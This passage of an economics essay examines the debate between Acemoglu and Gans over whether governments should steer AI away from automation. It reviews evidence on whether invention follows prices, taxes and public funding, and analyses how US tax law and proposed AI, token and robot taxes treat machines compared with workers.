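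### What the market gets wrong

Economists usually want to know what a market has failed to price, such as the pollution from fossil fuels, before they recommend correcting it. Gans finds no equally clear failure in the market for AI, and calls the nine policies a "laundry list" with no obvious connection to a bias against particular kinds of AI.

The best answer from those who favour steering AI is the wage gap in Acemoglu's model, where an employer pays £100 a day for labour worth only £85 elsewhere and so automates too readily. Acemoglu and Johnson use the term "so-so automation" for automation that displaces workers but raises productivity little, and their examples include self-checkout machines that don't work well.

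Gans doubts that AI will be used this way. Companies have to reorganise before they can benefit from AI, so in his view they adopt it only where the gain is large. He cites programmers whose productivity rose by as much as 50 per cent with an AI assistant. High adoption costs would rule out many marginal projects, but they don't close the wage gap. If the machine and the reorganisation together cost £95 a day, the employer still buys the machine and society loses £10. Gans's argument is a reason to expect fewer wasteful projects, but only data on actual adoption could show how many remain.

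Gans has since identified a market failure himself, a "meaning externality", in *Replaceable but Employed*, a working paper from July 2026. When a company shows publicly that a machine can do a task, people who still do that task may feel that their contribution is worth less and find the work less meaningful, even though they keep their jobs and wages. SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026) quotes his conclusion that automation can "reduce the value of work before it eliminates jobs".

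An employer may bear part of the loss of meaning if unhappy staff leave or ask for more money, but an outside developer that demonstrates its product to the world bears almost none of it. This loss is an answer to Gans's question about what the market fails to price, and it gives developers too much reason to show that their products can replace people. Taxing it would be difficult, however, because nobody has a reliable way to measure it in money.

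### The Economist's attack and the replies

An August 2026 article in The Economist called Acemoglu "oddly unconvincing". Much of it concerned his work on why some countries are rich, but according to the Project Syndicate commentary, it also argued that his preference for steering AI rests on dubious assumptions and that he underestimates the technology's economic benefits. Smith quotes one of the article's anonymous sources, an economist who accused Acemoglu of using his models to support "populist policies that have been tried before and failed".

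Acemoglu said the article "feels like a hit piece", Hürriyet Daily News reported. Alberto Garzón, a Spanish economist and former government minister, replied more fully in Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers' Interests Is Heresy* (2026). He reports that The Economist found Acemoglu's approach pessimistic and unspecific, and he responds mainly with arguments from history.

David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, at first believed, like many others, that new machines would create enough jobs for the people they displaced. In 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles* admitting that machinery was "often very injurious" to workers. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute his change of mind to his time in Parliament, where he learned what was happening in the cotton industry. They add that the handloom weavers, whose wages collapsed, could not move into the new industries.

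Garzón's history is a fairly good answer to the charge of pessimism. It also answers Pethokoukis, who expects higher wages to follow "eventually" if AI raises productivity, because a weaver could spend a whole working life waiting for them. Jacobin's editors partly agree with The Economist about vagueness, since the caption to the article's photograph calls Acemoglu's proposals "all too vague".

The Project Syndicate commentary replies to that charge by listing policies, from limits on workplace surveillance to public funding for tools that complement workers. Some, such as equal tax treatment, are specific enough to become law. Others, including support for complementary tools, raise the problem of definition again. The commentary also suggests that The Economist has an AI agenda, and notes that the chief executive of its largest shareholder sits on Meta's board. That connection might explain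 why the magazine chose the subject, but it doesn't make the criticism wrong. The Economist also supports some regulation. By the commentary's own account, the magazine rejected laissez-faire in 2023 and called for better AI rules in July 2026.

Acemoglu's position on the benefits of AI is easier to test. In the essay that 虎嗅网 published in Chinese, he predicts that AI will be able to completely take over less than 5 per cent of work in the next ten years, because whole jobs demand more reliability than AI has. If AI spreads much faster, The Economist will have been right about his forecast. That would not necessarily weaken the case for steering AI, because faster automation would also displace more workers.

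### Who would capture the policy

If a government rewards tools that help workers, every profession has a reason to argue that its own members are the workers who should be helped. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, and gave occupational licensing as one example. Doctors could correctly say that a diagnostic tool for nurses makes medical expertise less valuable, and under the definition that Gans criticises, they could ask the government to stop supporting the tool.

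Acemoglu and colleagues don't want this result, since they propose to loosen occupational licensing. But Gans points out that doctors would hardly consider that reform pro-worker. It may be good policy, but it lowers the price of doctors' expertise so that other people can use their own, which is hard to describe as making expertise more valuable.

Technology companies could also capture the policy. Gans interprets the proposed rights over workers' expertise as something like stronger copyright. If developers had to pay for the material they train on, the largest companies could afford it most easily, and new competitors might be unable to enter the market. Subsidies for human-centred AI would also reward companies that are good at describing their products as human-centred. Klinova and Korinek noticed in 2021 that some AI firms already advertised their products as "augmenting" people.

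However, refusing to steer AI does not remove incumbents' influence, because companies also lobby to keep existing tax breaks and contracts, and a few laboratories already make many of the decisions. In his exchange with Gans, which Gans collected in October 2026, Acemoglu writes that the interests of AI's leaders differ from those of American workers. He rejects the argument that competition between laboratories is enough to produce a socially useful direction, and thinks democratic institutions should decide it. Gans agrees that people in the laboratories impose their own choices on everyone else, sometimes without users noticing. Both men fear concentrated power, but Acemoglu sees it mainly in the companies, while Gans worries that strict control in advance would increase it by leaving experimentation "in the hands of the few".

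These risks are a reason to prefer simple rules that apply to everyone. A uniform tax rate, for example, gives lobbyists less to ask for than a grant programme in which officials judge each application.

### Taxing the winners afterwards

If officials cannot tell which tools will help workers, they could let companies build whatever is most profitable, then tax the gains and compensate those who lose. This requires less foresight, because the government can wait to see who has lost. Pethokoukis favours a version of this approach that includes education, training, competitive markets and stronger safety nets. Tadepalli also wants policy to concentrate on redistribution, and considers the half of the nine proposals that would change incentives to be redistribution under another name.

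Taxing software and labour equally can change the direction of technology as well as redistribute income. Some employers will buy different tools, and developers who follow profits will invent different ones.

Compensating workers works well when a machine creates a large gain. Suppose a machine costs £60 a day and replaces a worker who earned £100 and could earn £85 elsewhere. The employer saves £40 and the worker loses £15. The government could take £15 from the employer, give it to the worker and leave the employer £25 better off. If the machine costs £90, the employer saves only £10, which is less than the worker's £15 loss. Redistribution can therefore make up for the losses from the most productive kinds of automation, but not from so-so automation, where the worker loses more than the employer gains.

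Klinova and Korinek object that redistribution makes workers retrain and taxpayers fund their benefits, rather than placing the burden specifically on the companies that caused the disruption. A tax on AI profits would meet part of this objection. It would do less for a call-centre worker in Manila who loses a job to an American chatbot, because the United States would collect the tax and has no system for paying benefits to people in the Philippines.

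Some losses are also hard to compensate with money. More in Common surveyed 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India for Julian Jacobs, a researcher at Oxford and Google DeepMind. According to SmarterArticles, one in five workers said they would refuse to leave their jobs even for a guaranteed income of 120 per cent of their salary. People may answer differently when the money is real, but those who meant it would still be worse off if a payment fully replaced their wages.

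## Does invention follow prices, taxes and public money?

Inventors may respond to incentives only slightly, and a subsidy that redirects very little research costs more than it is worth.

How invention responds to demand is hard to measure because a successful drug creates its own market, so big markets and new drugs would go together even if companies ignored demand. To get around this, economists look for changes in prices or demand that are unrelated to recent scientific advances. *Innovation* (2021), a survey of the field by Bryan and Williams, says that such changes are hard to find and that new ideas are hard to value. Most researchers count patents or approved products, which are a better guide to where inventors worked than to how much their inventions were worth.

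### Drugs for an ageing generation

As American baby boomers aged, demand shifted from drugs that young people use to drugs that middle-aged people use. *Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) estimated which age groups used each type of drug, then calculated how changes in population and income alone would have altered each market. It compared these potential markets with the new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration approved.

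When a potential market grew by 1 per cent, the number of new non-generic drugs rose by about 4 per cent. In a second set of data, a 1 per cent rise in the potential market went with a rise of about 4 per cent in actual sales. The number of new drugs therefore grew roughly in line with sales, which makes the first figure more plausible.

That conversion from potential to actual sales is the weakest step. *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2015) used newer methods and data and found a much smaller effect. It estimates that a 10 per cent larger expected market leads to about 2.3 per cent more new drugs, whereas Acemoglu and Linn's result implies about 10 per cent. It also estimates that each additional drug with a new active ingredient requires about $2.5 billion of extra revenue.

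Governments have also changed drug markets directly. Acemoglu's *Distorted Innovation* describes Amy Finkelstein's study of American policies that made certain vaccines more profitable, such as a 1991 recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B. Clinical trials of the affected vaccines became about 2.5 times as likely. Finkelstein found no matching increase in patents, perhaps because companies already had the knowledge they needed. So the policies may have brought existing science to patients sooner without producing much new science.

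Patent law also influences what gets invented. A patent lasts for a fixed term, so a treatment that takes longer to test has less protected time on the market. Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams found that this strongly favours treatments for late-stage cancer over early treatment and prevention.

### Fuel prices and cleaner cars

Fuel taxes have changed at different times in different countries, and carmakers depend on different countries for their sales. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency and Directed Technical Change*, the working-paper version of a 2016 article, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2012) used these differences to calculate a separate fuel price for each of 3,423 firms and individual inventors. Each price was an average across countries, weighted mainly by where the firm or inventor had sought patents before 1986. For a firm with 20 patents in the United States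 and ten in Japan, American prices would count about twice as much as Japanese ones.

Between 1986 and 2005, a 10 per cent higher fuel price was associated with about 10 per cent more patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars, and about 6 per cent fewer on combustion engines. Firms also tended to stay with the technology they already knew. A firm with 10 per cent more combustion patents later filed about 5.6 per cent more new combustion patents, but only 1.4 per cent more patents on clean cars.

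Aghion and colleagues then simulated future patenting. With fuel prices held at their 2005 level, the world's stock of clean car patents would overtake the dirty stock only well after 2030. A permanent 40 per cent price rise in 2006 would bring that forward to 2020. The price rise had much less effect when they removed path dependence from the simulation, so that clean inventions no longer made further clean inventions more likely.

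The size of the effect depends on the statistical method. With one common alternative, the response of clean patents became too small to distinguish from zero, while the response of combustion patents became about four times as large. Aghion and colleagues suspect that this method does not suit their data. They also measured patents rather than sales, and a carmaker can patent a battery without ever selling an electric car.

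In the same study, government subsidies for research on cleaner cars had no measurable effect on patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars, but they did increase patents on more efficient combustion engines. Most of the money was for energy efficiency, so the subsidies seem to have increased the kind of research they paid for.

Climate policy has redirected research in other industries too. *Green Innovation and Climate Policies*, a lecture (Hémous, 2024), cites a comparison of firms in the European Union's carbon market with similar firms outside it, which found that the scheme raised green innovation by about 10 per cent. It also cites research on the 1987 Montreal agreement to reduce CFCs, the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. After the agreement, patents and scientific articles on CFC substitutes increased compared with those on similar chemicals.

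Incentives can also discourage clean research. American green patents surged while natural gas was expensive, then declined after the shale boom made it cheap. Gas pollutes less than coal, but Hémous and his co-authors calculate that the boom also drew research away from green energy. Hémous warns that when a country taxes carbon alone, polluting industries may move abroad and attract more dirty research there. He proposes combining subsidies for clean technology with a tax on trade.

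### When workers become scarce

For automation, the relevant price is the cost of labour. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, studied countries where the workforce was ageing. Younger and middle-aged people do most of the manual work in factories, so ageing makes these workers scarcer and gives firms a reason to buy robots.

Acemoglu and Restrepo measured ageing by the ratio of workers over 56 to those between 21 and 55. When this ratio rose by ten percentage points, a country added 1.6 more robots per thousand industrial workers between 1993 and 2014, more than half the average increase of three. Ageing alone explained about 35 per cent of the differences between countries. Automation might itself have changed the population, for instance by attracting or discouraging migrants, so Acemoglu and Restrepo also predicted ageing from birth rates decades earlier and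 found a similar result.

Countries that aged faster also filed more patents on automation and exported more automated machinery. They did not patent or export more in other technologies, which makes it less likely that they were just more inventive in general. But Germany, Japan and South Korea, which aged quickly, also had strong manufacturing industries that could use robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo controlled for many differences between countries, but they could not compare a large number of countries that were alike in everything except age. They found a similar pattern among local areas within the United States, although they had to use the presence of companies that install robots instead of counting the robots.

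Antoine Dechezleprêtre, David Hémous and two colleagues measured the effect of wages more directly. As Acemoglu reports, they used the text of patents to identify automation inventions and combined these with economic data from 41 countries. Firms produced more such inventions when low-skilled workers' wages rose, and fewer after Germany's Hartz reforms reduced workers' protection. The results depend on whether patent text reliably identifies automation, and the drop after the Hartz reforms may reflect other changes in Germany at the time.

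Employers can also respond by adopting machines that already exist. After the United States ended the Bracero programme, which had brought roughly half a million Mexicans to work on its farms, farm wages hardly changed. Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel concluded that farmers had mechanised instead of paying more.

These findings support the claim that automation responds to economic conditions, but they also suggest a problem with a policy that some of its supporters favour. Strengthening workers' bargaining power makes labour more expensive, which may encourage the automation the policy is meant to discourage. A government could avoid this by also making automation less attractive, or by reducing the taxes that employers pay on labour.

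### What public research money changes

Public money changes the direction of technology only if it adds to private research in the chosen field instead of replacing it. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen tested this in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2020), using defence budgets, which rise and fall largely for military and political reasons. They studied industries across rich countries as well as individual French firms. When public funding for research rose by 10 per cent, private spending on research in the same industry or firm rose by roughly 5 per cent. However, research spending is only indirect evidence of what firms invented. Firms may also have invested partly because they hoped to sell to defence ministries.

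*America, Jump-Started* (2023), by Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat, looks for longer-lasting effects. During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development funded urgent work on technologies such as radar and penicillin. The paper compares places and technical fields that received more of this funding with those that received less. The places with more funding were still producing more patents decades later, and American invention as a whole had shifted towards the fields the office had funded.

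This is some of the best evidence that a temporary public programme can redirect research for a long time. But the office gave much of its money to laboratories that were already strong and might have grown anyway. It also had a military customer for whatever worked, which peacetime research agencies often lack.

The way officials choose projects also matters. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell et al., 2021) compares companies that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost in two types of competition run by a US Air Force programme for small companies. In conventional competitions, officials asked for a particular technology, while in open ones companies could propose anything that might be useful to the Air Force. Winning an open competition led to more venture capital and more patents, while winning a conventional one mainly helped companies win further awards from the same programme.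 The two types attracted different companies, so the format may not explain the whole difference, and venture capital is a poor measure of value to the public.

Acemoglu cites a similar contrast in industrial policy. South Korea's support for the heavy and chemical industries as a whole raised productivity, but recent Chinese subsidies to individual firms did not.

Bryan and Williams report estimates that research returns at least 20 per cent a year to society, and that the total benefit is at least twice what the firm doing the research earns. These averages justify more spending on research, but a government can't use them to choose which research to fund.

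### Acemoglu's estimates of the damage

In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu used data from three settings to estimate how far the market's direction of innovation differs from the one his imaginary planner would choose. For automation and cars, he reused the data on ageing and fuel prices. For health, he used data on 279 diseases in 193 countries and measured how the number of medical articles on a disease responds to the harm the disease causes. The table gives his main results for changes over five years. In the fourth column, 0.44 means that the planner would want 56 per cent less of the harmful technology, relative to its alternative, than the market produces.

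| Setting | Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Path dependence (δ) | Planner's ratio ÷ market's | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation against other technology | 1.69 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 1% |
| Cure against prevention | 1.10 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 6% |
| Dirty against clean energy | 2.73 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 3% |

The estimates of how inventors respond are more reliable than the estimates of harm. For automation, the apparent mistake in units described earlier accounts for almost all of the distortion. The ageing data still show that automation patents respond to a shortage of workers, but they cannot show that there are too many such patents.

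The health estimate has a different weakness. Acemoglu had no detailed data separating research on prevention from research on cures, so he measured how research moves between diseases and applied the result to the choice between prevention and cure. A scientist might switch easily from studying one cancer to studying another, but not from cancer drugs to vaccines. Acemoglu also estimated markups from the accounts of listed companies, many of which sell several kinds of product.

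As a check, Acemoglu ignored markups and compared the health benefits of 71 medical technologies. Preventive ones produced about 60 per cent more healthy years of life per dollar, which makes the planner's ratio 0.58 of the market's and the welfare loss 18 per cent. This welfare loss is larger than the first method's, but the distortion of technology is smaller, not larger as Acemoglu writes, because 0.58 is closer to 1 than 0.43 is. Both methods imply that there is too little prevention, but their estimates of the welfare loss differ threefold.

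For energy, he used car patents to represent the whole sector. The result also depends on whether he counts damage outside the United States. He started from an estimate that each tonne of carbon dioxide does $185 of damage worldwide, but his main calculation includes only the 14 per cent that falls on the United States, or about $26. If he counts all the damage, the planner abandons almost all fossil-fuel research. The welfare formula then stops working, because Acemoglu's method is an approximation that holds only for fairly small changes. Taken literally, the formula would mean that people could consume almost a million times as much. When he used ten-year periods instead of five-year ones, the response to fuel prices was no longer statistically significant.

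These estimates leave open whether a temporary subsidy could have a permanent effect. In every row of the table, δ is below 1/σ, which would mean that research drifts back to its old direction after a temporary policy ends, but this result follows from how σ was calculated. Acemoglu derives σ from δ and the long-run response to prices or ageing, using a formula that assumes the economy settles at a stable ratio. The formula always puts δ below 1/σ if δ is below 1 and inventors respond in the expected direction. For cars, lock-in would require σ to be above about 5.3, and only a separate measurement of σ could rule that out.

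### From cars and drugs to general-purpose AI

A fuel tax favours electric motors over petrol engines because they are different products. A general-purpose AI model, by contrast, can tutor children, write software and answer customer calls, so a government that discourages one of these uses barely changes the reward for building the model.

Suppose a developer earns £100 million a year from a model, including £20 million from a product that replaces call-centre staff. A new tax halves the revenue from that product, which reduces the developer's total revenue by 10 per cent. If AI research responded to revenue as drug research does, work on the call-centre product would fall by between 15 and 50 per cent, but work on the underlying model would fall by 2 to 10 per cent. The lower figures use Dubois and colleagues' estimate and the higher ones use Acemoglu and Linn's. These numbers are only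 illustrative, but it should generally be easier to redirect applications than underlying capability.

Two of the earlier findings fit this reasoning. The vaccine policies Finkelstein studied led to more trials but not more patents, perhaps because companies mainly applied what they already knew. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that ageing countries bought more robots but not more computers, which are also a general-purpose technology. But they studied a shortage of factory workers, and a shortage of office workers might have had more effect on computer purchases.

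Before a general model becomes a finished product, developers also train it for particular kinds of work, such as programming. Subsidies and government purchasing could influence this stage, but officials would again struggle to tell which training helps workers. Climate policy can rely on measured tonnes of carbon dioxide, but there is no comparable unit for how far an AI system replaces people. Patents are also a less complete record of invention in AI than in cars, because developers keep many training methods secret.

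Governments can influence underlying capability through the inputs that all large models need, such as chips. A historical parallel is the American Civil War, when a naval blockade cut off most of Britain's American cotton. Mills turned to Indian cotton, which their machines could not process properly. Walker Hanlon found that patents on spinning machinery then rose sharply, with no similar increase in weaving or outside textiles.

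American export controls have similarly made advanced chips scarce in China since 2022, which gives Chinese developers a reason to use less computing power. DeepSeek's efficient model of January 2025 fits this explanation, but DeepSeek might have found the same savings anyway. Hanlon could compare spinning with industries that the blockade had affected differently, and a single successful company offers no such comparison. More efficient training also makes AI cheaper for every purpose, so even if export controls encouraged it, they did not favour tools that help workers over tools that replace them.

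Who chooses the technology may also matter. *The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) points out that while an employer buys a robot and saves the wages, office workers often decide for themselves whether to use an AI tool. In the paper's theoretical model, a worker adopts a tool if it adds enough output to justify the time spent supervising it. That depends on how valuable a little more of each task would be, which may differ from how much time the worker already spends on it. A programmer who mostly writes code might gain more from a tool that tests code than from one that writes it.

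Koren and colleagues treat the abilities of AI tools as given, and mention only as a possible extension that those abilities might respond to training data and market incentives. But if developers do follow demand, they will build different tools for workers who want help than for employers who want to save on wages. A tax on wages would increase employers' demand for wage-saving tools much more than workers' demand for help.

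## Does the tax system favour machines over workers?

A government that taxes wages more heavily than software makes automation cheaper relative to labour, even if it doesn't intend to. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) measured this tax gap in the United States and concluded that the country taxes labour too much and equipment and software too little, which leads firms to automate some work that people should still be doing.

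### How to measure the tax on a machine

Several taxes affect a firm's choice between buying a machine and hiring a worker, and Acemoglu and colleagues combine them into effective tax rates. For a machine, the effective rate is the share of its return that goes to tax instead of to the investors who paid for it. If a machine earns 10 per cent a year after wear and tear and the investors keep 9 per cent, tax takes a tenth of the return, so the effective rate is 10 per cent.

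That rate depends on the corporate tax, the tax investors pay on dividends and interest, and how quickly the firm can deduct the machine's cost from its taxable profit. If the firm can deduct the whole cost in the first year (full expensing), the corporate tax no longer discourages the purchase. At a rate of 21 per cent, the government in effect pays 21 per cent of the price and later takes 21 per cent of what the machine earns. A firm that borrows can usually deduct the interest as well, which can push the effective rate below zero.

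The effective tax rate on labour is the share of an employer's spending on a worker that the worker doesn't receive. Payroll taxes take 15.3 per cent of most wages, and income tax takes about 10 per cent. Workers also value a dollar of benefits such as health insurance at only about 65 cents. The total is 25.5 per cent, or 33.5 per cent after counting the public benefits that people lose when they take a job.

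The tax rate on labour has changed little since the 1980s. The rate on equipment and software fell from about 20 per cent in 2000 to 10 per cent in the 2010s, and to about 5 per cent after the tax reform of 2017. Faster deductions account for roughly half of the fall between 2000 and the 2010s.

### A worker and a program at the same price

Suppose an American company needs a job done for the next five years. It can hire a part-time worker for wages worth $100,000 in today's money, or buy equally good software for $100,000. The corporate tax rate is 21 per cent, and the employer's half of the payroll tax is 7.65 per cent. The last column of the table shows the result if the company had to deduct the software's cost in five equal yearly parts, starting now, with future tax savings discounted at 5 per cent a year.

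| | Worker | Software, deducted at once | Software, deducted over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price before tax | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Employer's payroll tax | $7,650 | 0 | 0 |
| Corporate tax saved | $22,610 | $21,000 | $19,090 |
| Final cost | $85,040 | $79,000 | $80,910 |

The company buys the software in either case, mainly because of the payroll tax. The timing of the deduction matters only when the choice is closer. If the software cost $106,000, the company would buy it if it could deduct the cost immediately, but would hire the worker if it had to spread the deduction over five years.

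Raising the corporate rate would not help the worker while full expensing lasts, because it would increase the value of the wage and software deductions in the same proportion. If the company borrowed to buy the software, a higher rate could increase the software's advantage, because the interest deduction would also be worth more.

The size of machines' tax advantage depends on who bears the payroll tax. It shrinks if employers pass their half on to workers through lower wages, and grows if workers get higher pay to cover their own half. Many companies now rent AI by subscription or by the token, a small unit of text. They can deduct these fees immediately under any version of the law, so depreciation rules affect them only through the prices that data-centre owners charge.

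Hemel (2019), in *Does the Tax Code Favor Robots?*, disputes that the tax system favours machines and asks whether a robot is capital or "embedded labor". Engineers pay tax on the wages they earn for building a robot, and those wages are part of its price. Comparing a taxed worker with an untaxed machine therefore exaggerates the difference in tax, although less so for AI, because much of its cost is chips and electricity.

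### The rates the model recommends

A standard rule of public finance is to tax less whatever people would supply much less of if the government taxed it. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that when the share of income people keep after tax rises by 1 per cent, the supply of labour rises by 0.7 per cent and the supply of capital by 0.65 per cent. On these figures alone, the two tax rates should be similar. But Acemoglu and colleagues also include the wage gap of about 15 per cent that Acemoglu later used in *Distorted Innovation*. With this gap, employment is too low even without taxes, which is a reason to tax labour less.

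In the model, the best rates are 18.2 per cent on labour and 26.7 per cent on capital, roughly the reverse of what the United States had in the 2010s. The table compares those rates with reforms a government might adopt if it could not change both taxes freely.

| Reform | Labour tax | Capital tax | Automation tax | Employment | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2010s) | 25.5% | 10% | 0 | n/a | 56% |
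| Best rates | 18.2% | 26.7% | 0 | +4.0% | +0.8 points |
| Automation tax only | 25.5% | 10% | 10.2% | +1.1% | +1.9 points |
| Automation tax and lower capital tax | 25.5% | 8.4% | 12.9% | +1.6% | +2.4 points |
| Automation tax and lower labour tax | 24.9% | 10% | 13.1% | +2.0% | +2.5 points |

The automation tax is narrower than a tax on all robots because it applies only to machines in tasks that people can do almost as cheaply. At a rate of 10.2 per cent, firms automate a task only if doing so cuts its cost by more than 10.2 per cent, so the tax discourages only so-so automation. Machines that are far better than people at their tasks make other workers more productive, which is why the model can include both an automation tax and a lower tax on capital in general.

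The best tax rates raise employment the most but the labour share the least. They make all machines more expensive, including ones that firms can't easily do without, so firms spend a larger share of their income on those machines.

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare the capital tax cuts made between 2000 and the mid-2010s with a labour tax cut of the same total cost. In their model, the capital tax cuts raised employment by 1 per cent, and each extra job cost the government about $163,000 in revenue. The labour tax cut would have raised employment by 3.6 per cent, at about $46,000 a job.

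But taxes explain little of the long decline in the labour share. In the model, all the capital tax cuts from 2000 to 2018 lowered the share by less than half a percentage point, whereas in private business outside farming it fell by seven points between 1980 and 2017. Moving to the best tax rates would also raise welfare only slightly, by the equivalent of 0.38 per cent of consumption.

### What other economists disputed

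The most important objection concerns how readily people supply capital. Zwick (2020), in *Comments on “Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?”*, points out that economists usually think capital responds much more strongly to tax than labour does. One study of equipment incentives put the response at between 6 and 14, compared with 0.65 in the model. Robert Hall suggested that if the response were unlimited, the best tax on capital would be around 10 per cent, which was the US rate in the 2010s. Acemoglu replied that a single firm can attract capital easily but that savers as a whole respond much less. The model still shows a bias against labour when the response is raised to 1, but nobody has settled whether the true figure is much higher.

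Zwick also objects that the model includes a flaw in the labour market but none in the capital market, where small firms may struggle to borrow. When Acemoglu and colleagues add an equally large flaw to the capital market, the benefits of reform fall by about half. Lawrence Katz, who also commented on the study, thinks the flaw in the labour market has shrunk as American workers have lost bargaining power, which would weaken the case for favouring employment.

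Evidence on faster deductions is mixed. As Zwick notes, they change when a firm deducts a cost but not how much, so they are worth little when interest rates are low. Studies of American firms and counties found that the deductions increased investment and either raised employment or left it unchanged. This is consistent with the model, which predicts that capital tax cuts create some jobs, but fewer than labour tax cuts would. However, another study found that firms buying more equipment in response to the deductions hired more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones, so some people can lose out even when total employment is stable.

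Both discussants doubted that an automation tax could work in practice. Tax officials would again have to distinguish software that replaces a clerk from software that helps one, and Zwick predicted that firms would relabel their purchases, as they already do to get faster deductions. Some consultants specialise in reclassifying parts of new buildings as equipment. Katz added that automation can protect jobs in industries with foreign competitors, and cited French evidence that it increased employment in such industries. Acemoglu agreed that the automation tax needed rethinking, but said that cutting payroll taxes and reducing subsidies for capital would still help.

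### What is law in 2026

The 2017 reform allowed full expensing of most equipment only until 2022, after which the deduction began to shrink. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, signed on 4 July 2025, permanently restored full expensing for eligible property that a business acquired after 19 January 2025 (IRS, 2026). The law also relaxed the limit on how much interest businesses can deduct, according to Leddy's *R&E provisions in the new tax act*. The 2020 study's estimate of 5 per cent was based on full expensing, so it is a reasonable guide to the present rate on equipment and software, though the new interest rule could lower that rate for companies that borrow.

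The same law lets companies deduct the cost of domestic research immediately, rather than over several years as they had to from 2022 (Morgan Lewis, *New Section 174A Restores Domestic R&E Deductibility*, 2025). They must still spread the cost of foreign research over 15 years (Plante Moran, *OBBB restores expensing of domestic Section 174 R&E costs*, 2025), so the law gives AI companies a reason to do their research in the United States.

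Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. This total covers much more than AI. Any part that comes from faster depreciation postpones tax, because a company that deducts the full cost of a server this year cannot deduct it again later.

States offer their own tax breaks for data centres. Reason Foundation's *Data center taxation should be guided by sound policy, not short-term gains* counts 38 states that do so. In 37 of them, the main benefit is a sales tax exemption for equipment, including chips, servers and cooling systems.

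In 2026, legislators in at least 25 states introduced bills to restrict or repeal these exemptions, but only eight states passed one, according to CBPP, a Washington think tank. Maine was the only state to repeal all its subsidies. The governors of Illinois, Massachusetts and Ohio paused their programmes. Washington State ended an exemption for some server and power equipment, according to Thomson Reuters' *States diverge on data center tax incentives*. In Virginia, the legislature ended its regular session without a budget because of a dispute over the exemption, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Sound policies, not subsidies*.

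Like more efficient training, a data-centre exemption favours AI over labour in general, but not one kind of AI tool over another.

### Proposals to tax robots, tokens and computing

Several members of Congress have proposed taxing AI itself, but none of their plans is law yet. In August 2026 Representative Casar and two other House Democrats announced a bill (*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). One of them, Sara Jacobs, said it would tax "certain uses of AI, especially when they lead to job cuts" (quoted in Thomson Reuters, *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*). The bill includes a tax on tokens, and the revenue would pay for work in construction, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a broader tax that could fund direct payments to Americans.

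Senator Mark Kelly would tax technology companies to finance an "AI Horizon Fund" for workers, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). Senator Ron Wyden would limit tax benefits for new data centres and add an excise tax, according to Gordon and Patel's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*. Gordon and Patel complain that politicians are choosing between taxes before deciding what the taxes should achieve.

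A tax that raises money well may do little to change the direction of AI. A token tax would apply equally to the Aviation Maintenance Automator and the AMT Assistant, and might add more to the cost of using the Assistant if technicians had long conversations with it. A tax on layoffs, one of Ramzanali's 34 options, would target the replacement of workers more directly, but companies also lay people off because sales fall or managers make mistakes.

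Governments would also find it hard to define what they are taxing. An expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* asks, "What counts as one robot?" If the tax were on tokens, developers could redefine a token to reduce their bill. Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, argues that a heavy tax would raise too little to pay for large new programmes and would move AI development abroad. The risk of development moving abroad is more serious for a tax on data centres than for a tax on what American customers use, because a government can tax local sales wherever the computers are.

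### When theory supports a robot tax

Economists usually advise governments not to tax the things that businesses use to produce other things. Suppose a bakery pays a tax on ovens but not on labour. It will use fewer ovens and more bakers than it otherwise would, and produce less bread from the same resources. In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved that a government with a full enough set of other taxes should avoid this waste and tax final goods and incomes instead. *State Taxation of Data Centers* (Walczak, 2025) ties the sales-tax exemption for servers to this principle. Similarly, Korinek and Lee Lockwood, in *Future tax policy*, distinguish AI services that people consume from AI that businesses use in production, and would tax the two differently.

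The exceptions arise when a government lacks some of those other taxes. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles consider routine workers, whom robots can replace, and other workers, whom robots make more productive. If the tax office can see people's incomes but not which kind of worker they are, it cannot compensate routine workers precisely, and a robot tax helps by keeping their wages up. Today's routine workers are too far into their careers to change occupation, but younger people can choose other work, so the best robot tax falls to zero once today's routine workers retire.

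In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning reach a similar conclusion with fewer assumptions about the economy. They show that a tax on robots is justified if robots change the distribution of wages and the income tax can't fully offset this. The best rate depends on how much robots affect wages at each level of income, which economists can estimate. That rate may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality grows.

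*Inefficient Automation*, by Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi, gives a reason to slow automation that does not depend on wanting to reduce inequality. In its model, displaced workers need time to find new work and cannot borrow enough to live on in the meantime. Firms ignore this hardship when they decide how fast to automate. If the government can't fully make up for what workers are unable to borrow, slowing automation makes the economy more efficient.

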